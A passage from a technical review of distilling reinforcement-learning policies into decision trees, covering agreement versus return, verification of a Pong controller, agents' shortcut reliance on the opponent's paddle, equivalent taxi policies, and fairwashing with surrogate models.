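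Dispoto and colleagues also distilled a trading agent into a surrogate that follows a simple rule: buy when traders want to buy more units at the best price than others want to sell, and sell in the opposite case. They report that the surrogate makes money, but not how often the original agent follows the rule. Importance scores for the original suggest that it uses most of its many input variables.

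*When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) instead weights the original's actions by their advantage under the surrogate's own policy. An action that begins a maneuver only the original can finish has a high value if the original continues, but may have a low value if the surrogate takes over.

*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) trains the surrogate first for agreement and then for return. An algorithm fits an ordered list of logical rules to the original policy's actions, then edits the rules, keeping an edit only if it increases return. The main test is a grid world where an agent must fetch a key and open a door. It has 16,944 states, few enough to compute every return exactly. The edited rules reached the best possible return in all 15 training runs. Like the re-optimized LunarLander trees, the edited rules may differ from the original policy, and Garrido-Merchán presents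 this difference as how they surpass it.

### A benchmark of 40,000 surrogates

Kohler and colleagues compared the normalized returns of surrogates trained with behavior cloning, DAgger and Q-DAgger, which weights states by the reward at stake. They distilled about 35,000 policies for classic control, 5,000 for robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator and 400 for Atari games. The surrogates were linear policies, small networks, and ordinary and oblique trees of 4 to 128 nodes.

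DAgger beat behavior cloning on both classic control and MuJoCo. The surrogates almost always matched the original policy's return on classic control, but on MuJoCo they fell short of it on average. Q-DAgger couldn't be used on MuJoCo because its weights require Q-values for a fixed list of actions, and the MuJoCo robots use continuous forces. On Atari, only Q-DAgger and DAgger were compared, with five runs of each per game. Q-DAgger had higher returns than DAgger, but they were also below the original policy's.

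The Atari result suggests that weighting states by reward helps when a surrogate can't copy the whole policy. But Kohler and colleagues report no agreement scores, so the benchmark doesn't show whether the methods with the best returns also produced the most faithful surrogates.

### Trees with no original to imitate

Return can also be the only goal. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, search for the best tree of a given size without using another policy. They give an optimization program a full description of the task, including the probability of every transition between states. The program chooses the tree's tests and leaf actions, along with a number x(s,a) for how often the policy takes action a in state s, counting later steps less. It maximizes

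$$\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a),$$

where r(s,a) is the expected immediate reward. One set of constraints makes the frequencies consistent with the task's transitions. Another sets x(s,a) to zero unless the tree takes action a in state s.

On 13 small tasks, they compared these trees with VIPER trees that imitated an optimal policy. Both kinds had at most seven tests and eight leaves. The table shows some of the normalized returns, where 1 is the return of an optimal policy of any size.

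| Task | VIPER | Optimized for return |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation in three dimensions | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| XOR | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Tiger and antelope | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.80 | 0.43 |

With two hours of computation, direct optimization equaled or beat VIPER on 11 of the 13 tasks. Tic-tac-toe, with 2,424 states, was too large for the search to finish in that time. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) improves trees with gradients estimated from experience, so it does not need a full task description. It reports returns competitive with those of extracted trees.

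Imitation can use a small tree's leaves badly, as the frozen lake task shows. An agent crosses slippery ice to a goal while avoiding holes. The optimal policy often travels through the right side of the lake, so VIPER uses leaves to copy its actions there. But when the small tree controls the agent, the agent never reaches that side, and the tree has too few leaves left to avoid the holes on the left. The tree optimized directly for return uses its leaves for the states the agent visits. *SPOT* (2025) and *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) also identify this as a limit of imitation.

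A tree trained directly for return can be a good controller, and its rules fully describe its own decisions, but they don't explain any other model. Even if a network for the same task chooses similar actions, someone still has to measure their agreement before using the tree to predict the network.

### What a fixed number of leaves allows

A variation on the 100 rooms shows the conflict between return and agreement. The door that ends the walk is now the door on the right in room 50. The original policy takes the right door in rooms 1–49, the left door in room 50, the right door in rooms 51–80 and the left door in rooms 81–100. A tree that tests only the room number divides the rooms into consecutive blocks, one per leaf, so it needs four leaves to copy the policy exactly.

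| Leaves | Best agreement | Return of that tree | Best agreement with a return of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 0 | 21% |
| 2 | 99% | 0 | 70% |
| 3 | 99% | 0 | 80% |
| 4 | 100% | 1 | 100% |

With three leaves, the tree with the best agreement goes right until room 80 and left afterward. It matches the original in 99% of rooms, differing only in room 50. A tree that goes left in room 50 and right everywhere else completes the walk, but it matches the original in only 80% of rooms because it differs in the last 20. The loss of Li and colleagues is 1 + α for the 99% tree and 20α for the 80% tree. Training therefore selects the 80% tree if α is below 1/19, or about 0.053, and the 99% tree if α is above that. With four leaves, training selects the exact copy for any positive α.

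When α is zero, however, every tree that goes left in room 50 has the same loss, including the single-leaf tree that always goes left and agrees with the original in only 21% of rooms. Extra leaves allow a tree to have both high return and high agreement, but an objective that counts only reward does not favor trees that use those leaves for agreement.

In real tasks, a tree can need far more leaves for agreement than for return. In the three-dimensional navigation task, seven tests were enough for the optimal return, while a program that copies the optimal policy exactly produced a tree with 68 tests (a smaller exact copy may exist). *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) fits trees purely for agreement, and these have about 1,800 tests per agent at depth 15 and 4,200 at depth 20.

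Garrido-Merchán shows how fast the complexity of rules that test one variable at a time can grow as disagreement falls. If each of the d variables has B intervals, the best achievable disagreement along a slanted boundary between actions shrinks in proportion to 1/B, while the number of grid cells the boundary crosses grows like B<sup>d−1</sup>. Halving the disagreement therefore multiplies those cells by eight in CartPole, which has four variables, and by 128 in LunarLander, which has eight.

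Return doesn't always rise steadily with tree size either. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) remove rarely visited parts of a distilled tree and accept a cut only if return stays above a limit. On LunarLander with continuous engine power, return fell from 237 with 1,024 leaves to 138 with 116, then recovered to 206 with 32, though results varied widely between episodes. For the half-cheetah, the full tree of up to 1,024 leaves earned 5,023, compared with the network's 8,898. They report no agreement scores, so we can't tell whether the trees stayed close to the networks as pruning continued.

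Return and agreement can conflict for reasons other than the surrogate's size. A surrogate can beat a deterministic original only by disagreeing with it in some state the original visits. If the original is stochastic, a surrogate can also beat it by always taking the original's most probable action. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) offers this as one reason its surrogates outperformed a partly trained network, which sometimes picked worse actions at random.

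Suppose the original policy in the 100 rooms wrongly took the right door in room 50, ending its walk there every time. A tree that copied it perfectly would earn 0, and an auditor could see from the tree's rules exactly where the policy fails. A tree trained for return would go left in room 50 and earn 1, so its rules would not reveal the fault.

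## Pong: a proof about the tree and a shortcut in the agent

In Atari Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The agent controls one paddle and the game's program controls the other. Each miss gives the other side a point, and the game ends when one side has 21, so the return runs from −21 to 21. Researchers have used decision trees in Pong to prove that a controller is reliable and to find out what an agent bases its moves on. In both cases the tree is easy to study, but it is hard to show that what is true of the tree is also true of the network.

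### Measuring a tree's robustness

Bastani and colleagues used VIPER to extract a 769-node Pong tree that imitates a network that plays from screen images. The tree receives numbers instead: the ball's position and velocity, and the position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of the agent's own paddle. Bastani and colleagues give the count as seven numbers but list eight. The tree and the network both scored 21, the maximum.

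The researchers measured the tree's robustness, which is how far its inputs can change before its action does. Each leaf covers a box of states, bounded by the tests on the path to it. The robustness at a given state is the distance to the nearest box with a different action, where distance means the largest change in any single input. At five random states it ranged from 0.5 to 2.8, and each calculation took less than three seconds.

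Doing the same for a network is much slower. Reluplex, a program that verifies neural networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the five states and had not finished the last one after an hour. The researchers had trained this network separately on the list of numbers, so it is not the one the tree imitates.

Robustness means that a small error in locating the ball won't change the action. A robust policy can still choose the wrong action. For example, a policy that always moved up would be perfectly robust but would lose.

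### Proving that the paddle never misses

Proving that a controller never loses requires exact rules for how each state leads to the next. Bastani and colleagues had no such rules for Atari Pong, so they wrote a simpler game. The screen is 30 units wide and 20 high, and the ball bounces off the top and sides without losing speed. There is no opponent, only a paddle of length 8 that moves along the bottom, and the game ends if the ball gets past it. The state has five numbers, two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle's position. The ball's vertical speed is between 1 and 2 units per step.

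VIPER produced a tree of 31 nodes for this game, with 15 tests and 16 leaves. The proof has four steps:

1. Reduce an endless game to a short one. Even the slowest ball needs at most 40 steps to cross the screen vertically and come back. Suppose that from every state with the ball in the upper half, the ball is in the upper half again within 40 steps. The same then holds from the new state, and so on forever, so the paddle never misses.
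2. Divide the states into regions. Within one leaf the tree's action is fixed, and between bounces the next state is a linear function of the current one. The tree and the game together therefore follow a finite list of linear rules, each of which applies in a region with flat boundaries.
3. Write the claim as a single formula. With Y₀ for the states where the ball is in the upper half and f for the rules of the game, it is

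$$\Big(s_0\in Y_0\ \wedge\ \bigwedge_{t=1}^{40}s_t=f\big(s_{t-1},\hat\pi(s_{t-1})\big)\Big)\ \Rightarrow\ \bigvee_{t=1}^{40}s_t\in Y_0 ,$$

which says that if the ball starts in the upper half and the tree controls the paddle, the ball is in the upper half again at one of the next 40 steps.

4. Search for a violation. A program called Z3 looks for numbers that make the formula false. If it establishes that there are none, the claim holds for all of the infinitely many starting states.

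Z3 found a violation. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. The tree had played perfectly in ordinary tests, where an episode lasts at most 250 steps.

The researchers examined this case and found two repairs. The tree was taking a clearly poor action in one region of the state space, so the first repair added a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action there. The second left the tree unchanged and lengthened the paddle from 8 to 9. With either repair, Z3 proved in less than five seconds that no violation remained.

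They also verified trees for CartPole, using approximations of the physics. The table lists what they established about each controller.

| Controller | Model of the task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Toy Pong tree, as extracted | Paddle length 8 | Can lose |
| Toy Pong tree with an added test | Paddle length 8 | Never loses |
| Toy Pong tree, as extracted | Paddle length 9 | Never loses |
| CartPole tree that moves the cart right | Linear approximation, first 10 steps | Pole stays within the set limit |
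| CartPole tree with linear formulas in its leaves | Polynomial approximation | Returns to balance from any state within 0.03 of it |

The last tree imitates a controller that engineers compute from the equations of motion, rather than a neural network. Bastani and colleagues had first tried to prove stability, meaning that the system settles at its balance point, for a tree distilled from a network. That tree and the network both earned the maximum return of 200, but neither was stable, because the reward requires only that the pole stay up.

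### What would carry the proof over to the network

None of the table's rows describe a neural network. The toy Pong network earned the maximum return of 250 in all 50 test episodes, but that doesn't prove that it can't lose, because the unrepaired tree also played perfectly in tests and could still lose.

The network did not fail from the starting state where the tree failed, so a surrogate's faults don't necessarily carry over to the original either. But it is easier to check whether a fault carries over than whether a proof does, because one can run the network from the same state. Bastani and colleagues note that they cannot tell whether the network would fail from other states.

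High average agreement between the repaired tree and the network doesn't mean that the proof about the tree also holds for the network. Even if the two agree in 99.9% of the states the network visits, as many as a quarter of its 250-step episodes could contain a disagreement. When the ball is about to reach the bottom of the screen, one wrong move may make the paddle miss it. The average also leaves out starting states that the proof covers but the tests never used.

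The proof would carry over to the network if the two policies agreed in every state that the tree can reach from the starting states the proof covers, because they would then play identically. One could check this by searching each of the tree's leaves for a reachable state where the network chooses a different action. Each search involves only one decision by the network, while a direct proof about the network's play would have to follow up to 40 decisions in a row. But even one decision can take a long time to analyze, as the Reluplex times show, and those searches covered only small neighborhoods of single states. A search would also probably find disagreements, since nothing forces the network's action to change exactly where a 31-node tree's does.

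Safety doesn't require exact agreement, because in many states two moves would get the paddle to the ball in time. One could label each leaf with every action that seems safe there and prove that no sequence of permitted actions ever loses. The network would then only have to choose a permitted action in every reachable state. This condition is easier to satisfy, but someone would still have to verify that the network meets it.

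Test episodes can support a weaker conclusion. If the tree never loses, the network can lose only in episodes where the two policies disagree at least once. By the reasoning of Foster and colleagues, 300 independent episodes without a disagreement put the network's rate of losing below 1% with 95% confidence, for episodes of that length and starting states drawn in the same way. But the tree isn't needed for this bound, because 300 such episodes in which the network doesn't lose give the same one.

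### A tree that relied on the opponent's paddle

The toy game in the proofs has no opponent, so the proofs don't cover how an agent deals with one. In Atari Pong, many agents depend on the opponent's paddle in a way that isn't visible in their scores.

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) introduces SCoBots, agents whose decisions people can inspect in stages. The first stage lists the objects on the screen with their positions and other properties. The second computes relations between them, such as the vertical distance between two objects. A small network learns to choose actions from these quantities, and VIPER then distills it into a decision tree.

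The researchers read the Pong tree and found that it decided largely by the vertical distance between the two paddles and mostly ignored the ball. This works because the game's program makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a short delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, sampled every ten frames, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996. The researchers suggest that the paddle is also the more dependable cue because the ball flickers on the screen.

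They then tested whether agents needed to see the opponent's paddle by making it invisible while the opponent kept playing. SCoBots and ordinary networks that play from images both fell to about the level of random play. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, had not revealed this reliance on the paddle, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for a network that follows the ball and aims past the opponent.

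To remove the shortcut, the researchers took the opponent's paddle out of the SCoBots' inputs and trained again. The new agents could play whether or not the opponent was visible. In the ordinary game they averaged 17.5, while the agents with the paddle as an input averaged 17.2, a difference well within the reported variation. The return in the ordinary game therefore doesn't show whether an agent relies on the shortcut.

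### Altered games that separate the two cues

An image-based network might fail on a screen with one paddle missing simply because it never saw such a screen in training. In a milder variation called "lazy enemy", the opponent's paddle stays visible but stands still while the ball travels toward the agent. An agent that follows the ball should have no trouble with this change.

Delfosse had already used this variation to test SCoBots, and Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) applied it to a wider range of agents in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. Whenever the ball moved toward the agent, they overwrote the opponent's vertical position in the game's memory with its previous value. The agents had trained only on ordinary Pong. DQN is the algorithm from the MountainCar example, C51, i-DQN and M-DQN are variants of it, and PPO and IMPALA adjust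 the policy directly. The scores are averages of the middle half of the episodes. A random player scores −20.6 in both versions, and the last column shows how much of its lead over that score each player kept.

| Player | Ordinary Pong | Lazy enemy | Share of lead kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | 14% |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | 30% |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | 15% |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | 90% |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | 7% |
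| M-DQN | 20 | −16 | 11% |
| People with brief practice | −15.2 | −12.2 | 155% |

A score of −15 means losing by about 21 to 6. Five of the six agents went from winning to losing heavily. IMPALA's small drop could be chance, since the 95% intervals for its two scores overlap. IMPALA ranked fifth in ordinary Pong but first by a wide margin in the altered game, so the ordinary scores would have been a poor basis for choosing an agent.

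People played both versions badly. Their improvement could be due to chance, or to practice, since everyone played the altered game last. Still, their results give no sign that the change makes the game harder.

A drop in score does not by itself identify the cause. Agents in the same study also failed after changes that made other games trivial. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, stopping all the cars cut the DQN agent's crossings from 27 to none, while people's rose from about 18 to 36. Some of the failure in Pong may also come from unfamiliar situations rather than the shortcut. But other evidence supports the shortcut explanation, because a tree had already pointed to the opponent's paddle, and agents trained without that input did not need it. A more direct test would put the ball above the agent's paddle and the opponent's paddle below it, or the reverse, and record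 which way the agent moves.

Newer software makes such tests easier to set up. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) provides rewritten versions of more than 45 Atari games, in which researchers can edit the rules and object positions directly, and includes the lazy enemy as an option. The team trained PPO agents on the ordinary versions of 15 games, including Pong, and tested them on altered versions without further training. Return fell in most of the altered versions, including some that were easier to play. They caution that altering a game can also change which policy is best, so a lower score need not indicate a shortcut.

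### When a surrogate hides the shortcut

Suppose a network moves its paddle toward the height of the opponent's paddle, while a surrogate tree moves it toward the height of the ball. If the two rules give different moves in 2% of ordinary states, the tree agrees with the network in the other 98%. The tree may also earn at least as much reward as the network. Someone who reads the tree will conclude that the network follows the ball, and will expect the network to do well against a lazy enemy.

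Training for return can easily produce such a tree, because following the ball is a good way to play. Training for agreement can also produce one if the tree's inputs leave out the opponent's paddle. VIPER's 769-node tree seems to lack this input, since the only paddle in the list Bastani and colleagues give is the agent's own. Whether their network relied on the opponent's paddle is unknown. If it did, as the later DQN agents seem to, the tree would have had to imitate those moves using the ball, and its perfect return would not have shown that it used different information from the network.

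Including the paddle among the inputs reveals the shortcut only if the fitted tree uses the paddle. When two inputs have a correlation of 0.996, a tree based on either will match the network almost equally well, and small chance variations in the data can decide which one appears in the rules. The SCoBots tree could therefore have used the paddle even if its network had relied on the ball. Reading the tree suggested the shortcut, and running the agents in the altered game then tested whether they relied on it.

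More training data from ordinary Pong would not help much. DAgger and VIPER add states that the surrogate reaches, but the opponent follows the ball whichever policy is playing, so the two cues stay correlated. Researchers need states in which the ball and the opponent's paddle are at unrelated heights. If the agent's paddle is halfway up the screen in these states, following the ball and following the opponent's paddle require opposite moves about half the time. The ball-following tree's agreement with the network would then fall from 98% to around 50%, while a tree that followed the opponent's paddle would still match the network. Researchers could also label these states with the network's actions and use them to train a better surrogate.

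In Pong, the agent still pursues its goal, but the shortcut gives it a poor cue. Goal misgeneralization is a related failure in which an agent's skills hold up in new situations but it uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) describes a case that the researchers found by reading a tree. Their method, SYMPOL, trains the tree itself by reinforcement learning, so the tree is the agent and there is no original network to compare it with. The tree solved its training task consistently, but its rules showed that it chose its path by checking for an object at one particular position. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava around it, the agent got stuck, and they retrained it on varied layouts.

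The case study shows this failure with pictures of the stuck agent. It illustrates that reading a tree can reveal such faults but does not measure how reliably it does so. It also avoids the problem in Pong because the tree is not a surrogate. If it were, the rule would not have shown whether the original network also checked that position, and the researchers would have had to test the network with the goal and the lava moved as well.

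## Policies that behave alike and differ inside

In Pong, a policy that follows the ball and one that follows the opponent's paddle choose different moves in at least a few ordinary states. Two policies can also take the same action in every state they reach and earn the same return, yet still respond differently to their inputs. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) trace the term's use in modeling to the statistician Leo Breiman, who applied it in 2001 to the many models that can fit the same data about equally well.

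### A hundred taxi policies trained on one dataset

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, looked for the effect in a simulated taxi that must deliver passengers without running out of fuel. The state has ten numbers: two each for the positions of the taxi, the passenger and the destination, plus the fuel level, whether the passenger is on board, the number of jobs completed, and a flag called "done". The policy can drive the taxi in four directions, pick up a passenger or drop one off. The first job is always the same, and later ones are random.

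A program called Storm calculated an optimal policy for completing five jobs. The researchers recorded the policy's action in every state of the task and trained 100 neural networks on these recordings by behavior cloning. Only the random seed differed between networks.

For each network, they then built a Markov chain, a map of all the states the policy can reach and the probability of each step from one to the next. The program that builds it starts from the first state, runs the network to get its action, and adds every state that could follow. It does the same for each new state until there are none left. The map branches where the next passenger could appear in several places. If two policies have the same map, nobody could tell them apart by watching the taxi, however many episodes they watched. Ordinary test episodes can't establish that two policies behave identically, because they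 might miss a rare chance event that would reveal a difference.

The 100 policies produced ten different maps. Eighty-two of them shared the same map, and all of those complete five jobs with certainty. The other 18 fail at least some of the time.

The researchers looked for differences among the 82 policies by measuring how strongly a small change in each input affects a network's output. They combined the results over the states in the dataset and ranked the ten inputs. The paper lists the rankings of 21 policies that each share theirs with at least one other, and nine different rankings appear in that list. If the list is complete, each of the other 61 policies has a unique ranking, so the 82 policies have 70 different rankings in total.

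The printed rankings are more alike than that count suggests. All of them put the "done" flag first and whether the passenger is on board fifth. Fuel and the taxi's two coordinates take places two to four in varying order, and the other five inputs take the rest. Any difference in order counts as a different ranking, so two inputs with nearly equal scores could swap places and create a new ranking. The paper doesn't give the scores.

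The method is also limited because it measures the response to tiny input changes that never occur in the task, where inputs are always whole numbers. But it always gives the same answer for the same network and states. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) shows that SHAP, a popular way of scoring inputs, can give different scores when researchers rerun the whole procedure for the same query, partly because it samples substitute values for missing inputs.

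### When the taxi gets a sixth job

The matching maps cover only states that the policies can reach from the start of a five-job task. The networks trained on other states too, but the study doesn't report whether the 82 agree there. The maps also record where each action leads rather than the action itself, so two actions with identical consequences would look the same.

Gross and colleagues took five policies with the same map but different rankings and increased the number of jobs. The table shows the probability of completing all the jobs.

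| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 or 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of the five | 100% | 87.5% | 42.3% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Majority vote | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Best choice among their actions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

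Gross and colleagues conclude that a majority vote beats picking one of the policies at random. That is true for six and seven jobs, but with eight jobs the vote always fails, while policy 2 alone succeeds 23% of the time.

The last row allows any action that at least one of the five policies would take, and Storm then computes the best choice at each step from a complete model of the task. The row therefore doesn't describe a policy that could drive the taxi by itself. The result means the five policies together always offer a way to succeed. Limiting the search to their actions also reduces it from 72,064 states to 6,209.

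The policies clearly differ in states that the five-job task never reaches. It is unknown whether the differences in the policies' rankings explain this, and the researchers leave the question to future work. The job counter may be partly responsible, because a count of five always meant that the task was over in training, but in the longer task the taxi has to keep driving.

### Two inputs that always agree

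Suppose an agent stands in the middle of a corridor with a yellow lamp at one end, and earns 1 for walking to the lamp. Its camera registers red and green light separately, and yellow light contains both. Let r be 1 if red light comes from the right, −1 if it comes from the left and 0 if there is none, and let g be the same for green light. The policy computes

$$w_r\,r+w_g\,g$$

and goes right if the result is positive, left if it is negative, and nowhere if it is zero. In training, r and g are always equal, so the result is (w<sub>r</sub> + w<sub>g</sub>)r. Any policy whose two weights have a positive sum therefore walks to the lamp.

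| Weights (red, green) | Yellow lamp | Red lamp on the right, green on the left | Green lamp alone, on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | Walks to it | Goes right | Stays put |
| 0, 1 | Walks to it | Goes left | Goes right |
| 3, −2 | Walks to it | Goes right | Goes left |

In training, the three policies agree in every state, earn the same return and have the same Markov chain. As in Pong, neither more training data nor DAgger would tell them apart. One altered test may not be enough either, because the first and third policies still agree when the lamps are at opposite ends and differ only when the green lamp is alone.

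Inputs that are correlated in the recordings sometimes stop being correlated when the surrogate takes control. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on recordings can predict braking well from the light. But when the network drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the network doesn't brake when it should. The researchers created a similar problem in Pong by printing the previous action on the screen. Networks trained with it predicted the expert's actions on new recordings better than networks trained without it, but scored lower when they played.

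A closed-loop test can expose the dashboard problem but not the corridor problem. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that finds a cup by looking for the bowl beside it. A closed-loop test cannot reveal this either, because the robot succeeds every time until someone moves the bowl.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, ran an experiment much like the corridor. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in small mazes, changing only the random seed, which also determined the mazes. They then gave each agent a choice between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly between the two colors, though many had no strong preference and those that preferred red had become somewhat worse at navigating. Because the experiment separated the inputs, it is stronger evidence than the taxi study about which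 input each agent used. But the researchers didn't check that the agents had acted identically in training, so it is weaker evidence about policies that behave alike.

Earlier training can also determine which input an agent relies on. Brown and Young trained agents to reach one object and then another in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and tested them on 276 pairs of objects. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for colors and shapes that the second object lacked. Two agents could therefore do equally well on their latest task but make different choices elsewhere, and a surrogate fitted only to that task would not reveal the difference.

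An agent may fail such tests because it can't cope with the new situation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checks for this by also scoring agents on the goal they seem to have learned instead. If an agent does badly on the intended goal but well on the other, it probably didn't fail from incompetence.

### One original, several explanations

If r and g always agree, a tree that tests only red light and a tree that tests only green light are both perfect surrogates for any of the three corridor policies. But at least one of the trees gives a wrong account of what the original policy uses.

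Ding, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020), in *CDT*, found that surrogates of the same LunarLander policy disagreed about which inputs mattered. The policy was a hand-written controller that they could rewrite as a tree, so they knew its actual rules. They fitted "soft" decision trees to it, in which each test weighs all the inputs and sends the state left or right with some probability. Three trees with the same depth and training settings matched the controller in 95.9%, 97.9% and 97.8% of test states. (The paper's main table gives about 88% for trees of this depth, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) The researchers calculated input importance in three ways, and with each one the results differed considerably between trees, even on the same recorded episode.

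They also measured the distance between the weights in the trees' tests. For slightly smaller LunarLander trees, which matched the controller in about 85% of states, the average distance was 0.50 between two surrogates, 0.84 between a surrogate and the original, and 0.92 between a surrogate and a random tree. The surrogates were only slightly closer to the original than to a random tree. In CartPole, the distance between surrogates was only 0.21, so the problem is less severe in some tasks. The measure can exaggerate differences, because reversing a test and swapping its branches changes the weights without changing any decision.

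Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, instead hold that a tree that approximates a model well "mirrors the computation" inside it. Their method generates extra inputs and labels them with the original model's outputs, so repeated extractions produce more similar trees. They extracted ten trees from a model that predicts diabetes risk. On average, two trees shared 52% of their nodes with 2,000 samples per test and 67% with 20,000, compared with 22% and 25% for an older method.

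But a repeatable explanation can still be wrong. In the corridor, a program that breaks ties in favor of the first input listed would produce the red-light tree every time, even if the original used only green. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) found that when surrogates of a simulator made similar predictions, they also ranked the inputs similarly. The paper argues that several different models are unlikely to settle on the same false pattern. The same problem limits this finding, because the models could easily do so if two inputs coincide throughout the data they share.

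When several surrogates are about equally faithful, someone can pick the one with the most convenient explanation. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Fairwashing* with a classifier that predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. The shares of men and women it predicted to be high earners differed by 13 percentage points. The researchers searched for rule lists that imitated the classifier but had a smaller gap. The one they selected matched 90.8% of the classifier's predictions and had a gap of 5.8 points. Gender ranked last in importance among the rule list's inputs, down from second in the classifier.

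A follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), tested four datasets. Surrogates less than half as unfair as the original model matched more than 81% of its predictions on criminal records and at least 90% on the other three datasets. Fidelity was similar for people whose data the researchers hadn't used for fitting, so checking a new group would probably not expose the manipulation. The researchers suggest calculating how much unfairness varies among all surrogates above a given fidelity. If it varies widely, someone could have chosen a surrogate that makes the model look fairer than it is. Comparing fidelity between groups can also help, but *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that no method can rule out fairwashing completely.

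These surrogates have a smaller gap than the original only because they don't always match its behavior. A perfect copy would have the same gap, but it could still hide the original's use of gender if another input always indicated gender.

### When behavior is enough

For some purposes, it doesn't matter how the original policy chooses its actions. Al-Tamari and Kadour built their pole-balancing tree to replace the network, so people only need to know whether the tree controls the pole well enough.

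Having many equally good trees is then an advantage. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Jia, Chen and colleagues (2025) distilled a policy that chooses the picture quality of streamed video. They generated every tree whose error, plus a penalty for each leaf, was within a set margin of the best, then used language models to compare the trees and pick one that developers would find easy to understand. The resulting trees had about a fifth as many nodes as an earlier distilled tree and performed better.

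Matching behavior is also enough to predict the original policy while the task stays the same. Any of the 82 taxi policies perfectly predicts where any other will drive during a five-job task. But it may be a poor guide to what the other will do with six jobs, or to whether the other depends on a sensor that might fail.

Showing a policy red and green light separately is enough to learn which one it follows, without looking inside the network. But tests of inputs and outputs can't show how the network arrives at its answer. One network might pass the red input r straight through, while another adds the green input g to r and then subtracts it again. The two would respond identically to every possible input. If an engineer later simplified the second network by removing the subtraction, though, it would start responding to green light.

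## What each score permits one to say about the original

High agreement lets people predict what the original policy will do, and high return lets them use the surrogate in its place. Other uses require evidence that neither score provides. In the table, agreement means how often the surrogate chooses the same action as the original in states the original visits. It counts as high only if it is well above the agreement of a policy that always takes the same action. Return counts as high if it is close to the original's or better.

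| Agreement, return | Replace the original | Predict its next action | Find its faults | Prove a property of it | Describe its inner workings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | Yes, if the reward covers what matters | Yes, in familiar states | Gives leads to test | No | Gives leads to test |
| High, low | No | Yes, in familiar states | Gives leads, many of them false | No | Gives leads to test |
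| Low, high | Yes, if the reward covers what matters | No | Yes, where its actions gain reward | No | No |
| Low, low | No | No | Rarely | No | No |

### Five uses for a surrogate

If a surrogate will replace the original, only its return matters, because the original no longer acts. Dhebar's balanced LunarLander trees landed in 93% of episodes although they mispredicted the network's action in more than a quarter of states. Surrogate A in the 100 rooms matched 99% of the original's choices but never finished the walk. The CartPole trees fitted to only 500 states had the lowest agreement in their series and also failed in about half of their episodes. Even a perfect return is not enough if the reward leaves something out, such as the motor wear that the pole-balancing tree's rapid reversals would cause.

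The surrogate's own crashes don't matter when it is used only to predict the original's next action, because the original stays in control. Surrogate A therefore predicts that action far better than surrogate B, even though B finishes the walk. Such predictions are reliable only in familiar states, since taxi policies that drove identically for five jobs drove differently on the sixth. Low agreement can also understate how well a surrogate predicts the original's behavior. In the pendulum task of Dispoto and colleagues, about four numbered actions produce nearly the same force, so a surrogate can choose the wrong action and still predict the motion.

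How well people can follow a surrogate is separate from how well it matches the original. Qian and colleagues showed 50 participants a decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man and asked them to work out the next action, but scored the answers against the tree's output, not the agent's. A perfect score would mean that people can read the tree. Their ability to predict the agent would still depend on how well the tree matches it.

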